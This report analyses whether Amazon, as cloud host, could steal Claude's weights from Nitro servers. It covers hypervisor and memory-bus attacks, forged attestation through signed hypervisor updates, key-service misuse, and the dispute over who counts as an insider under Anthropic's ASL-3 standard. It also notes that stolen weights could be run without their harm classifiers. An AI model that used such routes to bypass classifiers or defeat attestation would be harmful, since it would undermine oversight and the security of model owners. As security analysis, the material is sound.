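Hertogh and colleagues could still read some of the hypervisor's records about another virtual machine, and they left open whether any customer memory remained exposed in a similar way. They urged Amazon to publish the details of the defence, because security depends on those details. They also warned that an attacker could use leaked host data to exploit a second vulnerability. Neither company's monitoring detected the attacks, although versions of the exploit had run on both clouds for weeks.

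The team notified AWS and Google in May 2025 and made its findings public in August. Both companies deployed a fix for the specific weakness in the hypervisor code. Saidi wrote in AWS's reply, *Amazon EC2 defenses against L1TF Reloaded*, that the data of customers on Nitro was "not at risk" and that customers did not need to act. Security Boulevard's *A New Security Threat to Public Clouds From Old Vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that AWS credited Nitro's architecture as well as its patches. The comparison with Google supports this, since Google had also deployed defences against the original L1TF flaw.

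AWS sponsored part of the research, according to CyberScoop's *Researchers determine old vulnerabilities pose real-world threat to sensitive data* (2025). The sponsorship is a reason for some caution, but the team published its exploit code, and both companies reproduced the attack.

L1TF Reloaded itself is probably a small threat to frontier weights. It works only on older Intel processors, and the attacker must share a host with the victim. A developer that rents whole servers does not share them with other customers. The attack also reads data from the main processor's cache, so it would not directly reach weights in an accelerator's own memory.

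### Which layer each kind of evidence covers

| Evidence | Layer it covers | Servers it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| NCC Group review, 2023 | Design of the administrative APIs and of the process for releasing host software | Nitro production hosts as AWS presented them then, with no separate assessment of AI accelerators |
| AWS's earlier proofs | Some code in the boot firmware and the Nitro Controller | AWS's summary does not specify |
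| Isolation Engine proofs, 2025–26 | Source code that separates virtual machines, for the core operations | Graviton5 instances only |
| L1TF Reloaded, 2025 | The running hypervisor, against one kind of processor leak | C5 instances on older Intel processors |

Of this evidence, only AWS's proofs about the Controller cover code on the Nitro Cards, which hold the keys to customers' encrypted volumes. For accelerator servers, the main outside evidence that operators cannot reach the weights is NCC's 2023 review of the design.

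## Could Amazon itself still take the weights?

NCC Group's review covered what AWS's employees could do, but not what the company might choose to do or a government might compel it to do. A design that stops each employee from acting alone may not stop Amazon itself, which owns the buildings and servers and writes the firmware. Amazon also develops AI models that compete with Claude.

The weights on Amazon's servers have also become more dangerous if stolen. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced a model with strong hacking abilities, available only to a short list of approved organisations. Anthropic later offered Claude Mythos 5 by invitation and Claude Fable 5 to customers in general. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, the two have identical weights, but Fable 5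 has broader classifiers, the filters that block harmful requests. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights could run them without those filters, and would in effect have Mythos 5.

### What the two companies have said

In mid-2026 Amy Herzog, the chief information security officer of AWS, wrote in AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* that Mantle, the inference engine behind Bedrock, had launched with "industry-leading privacy and protection for model weights". The post does not explain what the protection is or which attackers it is meant to stop. On protecting weights, AWS's technical account of Mantle mentions only attestation.

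Anthropic also uses the phrase "zero operator access", but with a different meaning. *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* explains it as meaning that Anthropic's own personnel cannot reach the inference infrastructure. That reassures customers who don't want Anthropic to read their prompts, but it isn't a promise about Amazon's access to the weights. It also prevents Anthropic from logging in to these machines to check what is happening to its weights.

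Anthropic appears to have come closest to endorsing Nitro for this purpose in *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide it wrote with the AI security company Pattern Labs. The guide recommends that cloud providers restrict their operators' access to customers' data and model parameters, and gives Nitro as an example. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that outsiders have difficulty verifying how a provider has implemented such restrictions, but add that a third party has done so for Nitro, citing NCC. This gives NCC's work too much credit, since its reviewers examined the design and not the implementation.

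The passage describes a product that any model owner could use. It does not say that Anthropic relies on Nitro to protect Claude's weights, and Anthropic does not appear to have said so elsewhere.

### The dispute of November 2025

Anthropic had made a more general promise about theft in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force in 2025 included a security standard called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May of that year. The standard, reproduced in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), requires the company to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", and the attackers it covers include corporate espionage teams.

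In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who heads the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, argued publicly that Anthropic was probably breaking this promise. His argument had four steps:

1. The standard covers corporate espionage teams and makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
2. Anthropic's weights are in many ordinary data centres that these companies run, judging by the number of regions in which they offer Claude.
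3. A senior executive at one of the companies could give such a team almost unlimited physical access to a server holding the weights. The company could alter its access logs, or quietly direct a new Claude instance to a machine it had prepared.
4. A competent team with that much access could extract the weights from a running machine without great difficulty.

The second step needs care because a region that offers Claude may forward requests to another region. Anthropic lists 27 AWS regions where customers can call Claude through the Mantle endpoint. Seven of these, including Ireland, Tokyo and Ohio, can also process requests without sending them elsewhere, so copies of some Claude models must be present in at least those seven. Even seven regions would support Habryka's point that the weights are not confined to one specially guarded site.

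Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic extends ASL-3 protections to every environment where it deploys its models, including the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He would not discuss particular partnerships, so Habryka had no way to check this.

Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, answered that the scenario was outside the policy's scope. He pointed to an amendment of May 14, 2025, that excluded "sophisticated insiders". He also doubted that the cloud companies had teams whose job was to steal from their partners, or that executives would approve such a theft at anything like the current level of AI.

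The defence based on Nitro came instead from a forum user called novalinium, whose comment should not be read as Anthropic's position. Novalinium cited the zero-operator-access design and NCC's findings, and argued that Habryka had confused standing next to a server with having access to its data. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of breaking into it.

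### Attacking the hardware

Nitro's lack of a login does not protect against someone who attaches equipment to the server, and NCC did not assess that kind of attack. The main defence inside the machine is memory encryption. Two attacks that academic researchers published in autumn 2025, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, showed that it is weaker than many users assumed.

Both attacks used inexpensive hardware placed on the connection between a processor and its memory modules. Battering RAM worked on DDR4, an older type of memory, and TEE.fail on the newer DDR5. The encryption they attacked always turns the same data at the same memory address into the same encrypted value. An attacker on the connection can therefore recognise repeated values, or feed old ones back to the processor, without knowing the encryption key. TEE.fail also recovered keys used for signing attestations, which an attacker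 could use to make an untrustworthy machine look genuine.

The researchers attacked confidential-computing products from Intel and AMD, not Nitro. Nitro has its own attestation system, so the same forgery would not work on it directly. But Nitro hosts with Intel and AMD processors use those companies' memory encryption, and there is little reason to expect that encryption to do better on a Nitro host against an attacker who can attach hardware to the board. Intel and AMD consider such attacks outside the scope of their products' protections.

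Amazon might be able to take the weights by capturing one short key instead of copying the whole model out of memory. The data key that decrypts the weights passes through an instance's main memory when the instance unseals them. Amazon's storage service may already hold the encrypted file, which the company could then decrypt with the key.

Less is publicly known about attacks on accelerator memory. On large AI accelerators the memory sits in the same package as the processor, with no removable module to tap, so a physical probe is much harder to attach. The data inside is often unencrypted, however. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to bring an accelerator into a protected environment:

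| Approach | How weights reach the accelerator | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator has its own confidential-computing features | In encrypted form, for the accelerator to decrypt | Readable weights in the accelerator's private memory |
| The accelerator is attached to a protected environment on the main processor | Without encryption between processor and accelerator | The connection, as well as the accelerator's memory unless other features protect it |

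In one form of the second approach, the entire virtual machine counts as the protected environment, and the accelerator is inside it. This is close to how AWS describes its attested accelerator instances. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attaching an accelerator this way is "not airtight" and needs further protections, such as memory encryption and disabled debugging features. Their analysis does not cover the links between accelerators.

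Anthropic's own controls would probably not detect theft through the hardware. One of the main ASL-3 measures limits how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold weights, so sending out files as large as a model's weights over the network should take long enough for Anthropic to notice. Someone who reads the memory directly, or decrypts a copy that Amazon already stores, does not have to use that network. Anthropic's ASL-3 report describes two kinds of physical attack, break-ins at the company's offices and coercion of its employees, but does not mention tampering with a cloud provider's servers.

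### A company that vouches for itself

Amazon may have an easier way to steal weights than tapping memory, because it also controls the software underneath the instance. AWS could in principle write a version of the Nitro Hypervisor with a command to copy memory, sign it, and install it on one host. If Anthropic then started an instance there, the attestation document would show the image Anthropic had approved, with a valid signature. KMS would release the key, and the altered hypervisor could copy the weights once the instance had decrypted them.

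The customer would have little chance of noticing, because attestation covers the customer's software but not AWS's own start-up code. AWS, the company the customer wants protection from, also supplies Nitro's root of trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that any provider must guarantee that its hardware measures software correctly and that its signing key has not leaked. They also list malicious functions planted in a vendor's components among the risks that a model owner inherits. They have in mind an attacker who has compromised the vendor, but a vendor acting in bad faith could also plant such functions.

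The service that holds the encryption keys raises a similar problem. A well-built key service never gives out its keys, but the company that runs it can still make it use them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a cloud provider that runs the key service could bypass the access policies and decrypt the weights. They consider two alternatives, both difficult to engineer. The model owner can run a key service on its own machine, outside the provider's cloud, or run one inside the protected environment, so that the key never leaves it. With the first, Amazon would lose direct control over decryption, but on Nitro the owner's key service would still have to rely on an attestation signed by Amazon's system before releasing a key.

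A chip from another company can reduce this dependence. With AMD's SEV-SNP, which AWS offers on some AMD-based instances, AMD's hardware signs the attestation. Amazon would then have to defeat AMD's protections as well as misuse its own software. TEE.fail suggests that a company that physically controls the server might be able to do that, but this would be harder and more conspicuous than issuing a signed update.

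AWS's approval rules partly answer this objection. Several people must approve any change to host software, so one dishonest engineer could not install the altered hypervisor. An executive who ordered the change would need several people to cooperate, and any of them might refuse or report it. These are substantial obstacles, but Amazon sets the approval rules and can change them.

AWS's public statements, like its Service Terms, are mostly about its staff. For example, AWS writes that its architecture "means AWS personnel can't access your data". AWS does not appear to have explained how a customer could detect a change the company itself had authorised.

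Who can see data in Bedrock depends on what AWS decides to build, even where the default design excludes its operators. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes zero operator access as "subject to" exceptions for detecting abuse. AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days for automated checks. Some suppliers also require Amazon to have people review customers' inputs and outputs, and AWS's *Data retention* describes a setting that allows AWS staff to do so. These exceptions are public and do not involve weights.

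### Are a cloud provider's staff insiders?

Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed more about what Anthropic had promised than about the technology. The ASL-3 standard covers "internal employees", but a footnote sets different levels of protection according to their access. Anthropic committed to strong controls against basic insiders, who have neither standing nor temporary access to systems that process weights. Sophisticated insiders, who have standing access or can request temporary access, are out of scope. Before the amendment of May 14, 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic (2026).

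Habryka understood insiders to be people who work at Anthropic. On that reading, an Amazon executive who ordered a theft would be a corporate attacker, and the promise would cover the attack. Karnofsky considered it natural to include people at partner companies as insiders, and cited the US cybersecurity agency's general definition of an insider threat. Habryka thought this wider reading would exclude some 2,000 to 3,000 people from the threat model, when readers of the policy would have expected it to exclude 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to weights.

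The wording supports Habryka on who counts as an employee, because the footnote is attached to the phrase "internal employees" and Anthropic treats third-party environments under a separate heading. The footnote helps him less on access, because it refers to "systems that process model weights", and many data-centre staff could be said to have access to those.

Karnofsky then narrowed his position. He had taken "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves, and could not explain why the footnote was worded more broadly. He thought the standard covered employees of partner companies who could physically reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights. His impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them, but he said that the judgement was not his to make and that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted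 its partners' controls.

After this, the two were closer to agreeing on what the policy meant, but they still disagreed on whether Anthropic was meeting it. Both now read the policy as covering a technician at Amazon who tries to steal weights. It is less clear whether it covers a team acting on an executive's orders, since Karnofsky had first described that scenario as out of scope.

The controls that Anthropic requires of its partners include multi-party code review, protections against insider threats, audit logs and approval before anyone gains access to a model deployment. The partner operates these controls itself, so they restrain an employee such as the technician far more than they restrain management.

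Karnofsky said he would press for clearer wording in the next version of the policy. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy and separated its own plans from what it recommends for the industry. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. In it, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but the main text does not mention cloud providers and leaves unclear whether their staff count as insiders.

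For more dangerous capabilities, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to Security Level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND. That level is meant to withstand leading hacking organisations, including some backed by states. Once AI can automate the work of whole research teams, Anthropic recommends that developers also guard against insiders with the highest access, including the developer's chief executive. It does not commit to meeting either recommendation unless other companies do too.

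According to ai.rud.is's summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, the company's protections still cover corporate espionage but not sophisticated insiders or states using novel attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet withstand those attackers. It also expects weights to become harder to defend as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies in maturity.

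### How likely is such a theft?

Habryka himself thought a theft unlikely. He guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that at least one of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had an espionage team capable of it, but only about a 6 percent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the following year. Both figures cover three companies, so the figures for Amazon alone would be lower. His main complaint was that Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers, whether or not they were likely to try.

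The entrepreneur Max Hodak, arguing with him on social media, thought even this was too suspicious. Hodak's example was Microsoft, but the same deterrents apply to Amazon. Stealing a customer's trade secrets would probably be a felony, and executives could go to prison for it. The victim could also sue, and a company caught stealing would lose far more in market value than it could gain from the theft. Amazon has further reasons to hold back, because it is a major investor in Anthropic and its cloud business depends on customers believing that it leaves their data alone.

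Habryka answered that large companies sometimes commit serious crimes under commercial pressure, and gave Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests as an example. He could imagine the calculation changing if much of a company's value came to depend on having the best model and its executives thought they had less than a 10 percent chance of being caught. Anthropic would have trouble judging that chance, because copying weights leaves the original in place and Amazon keeps the records of who entered its data centres and what software it installed on its hosts.
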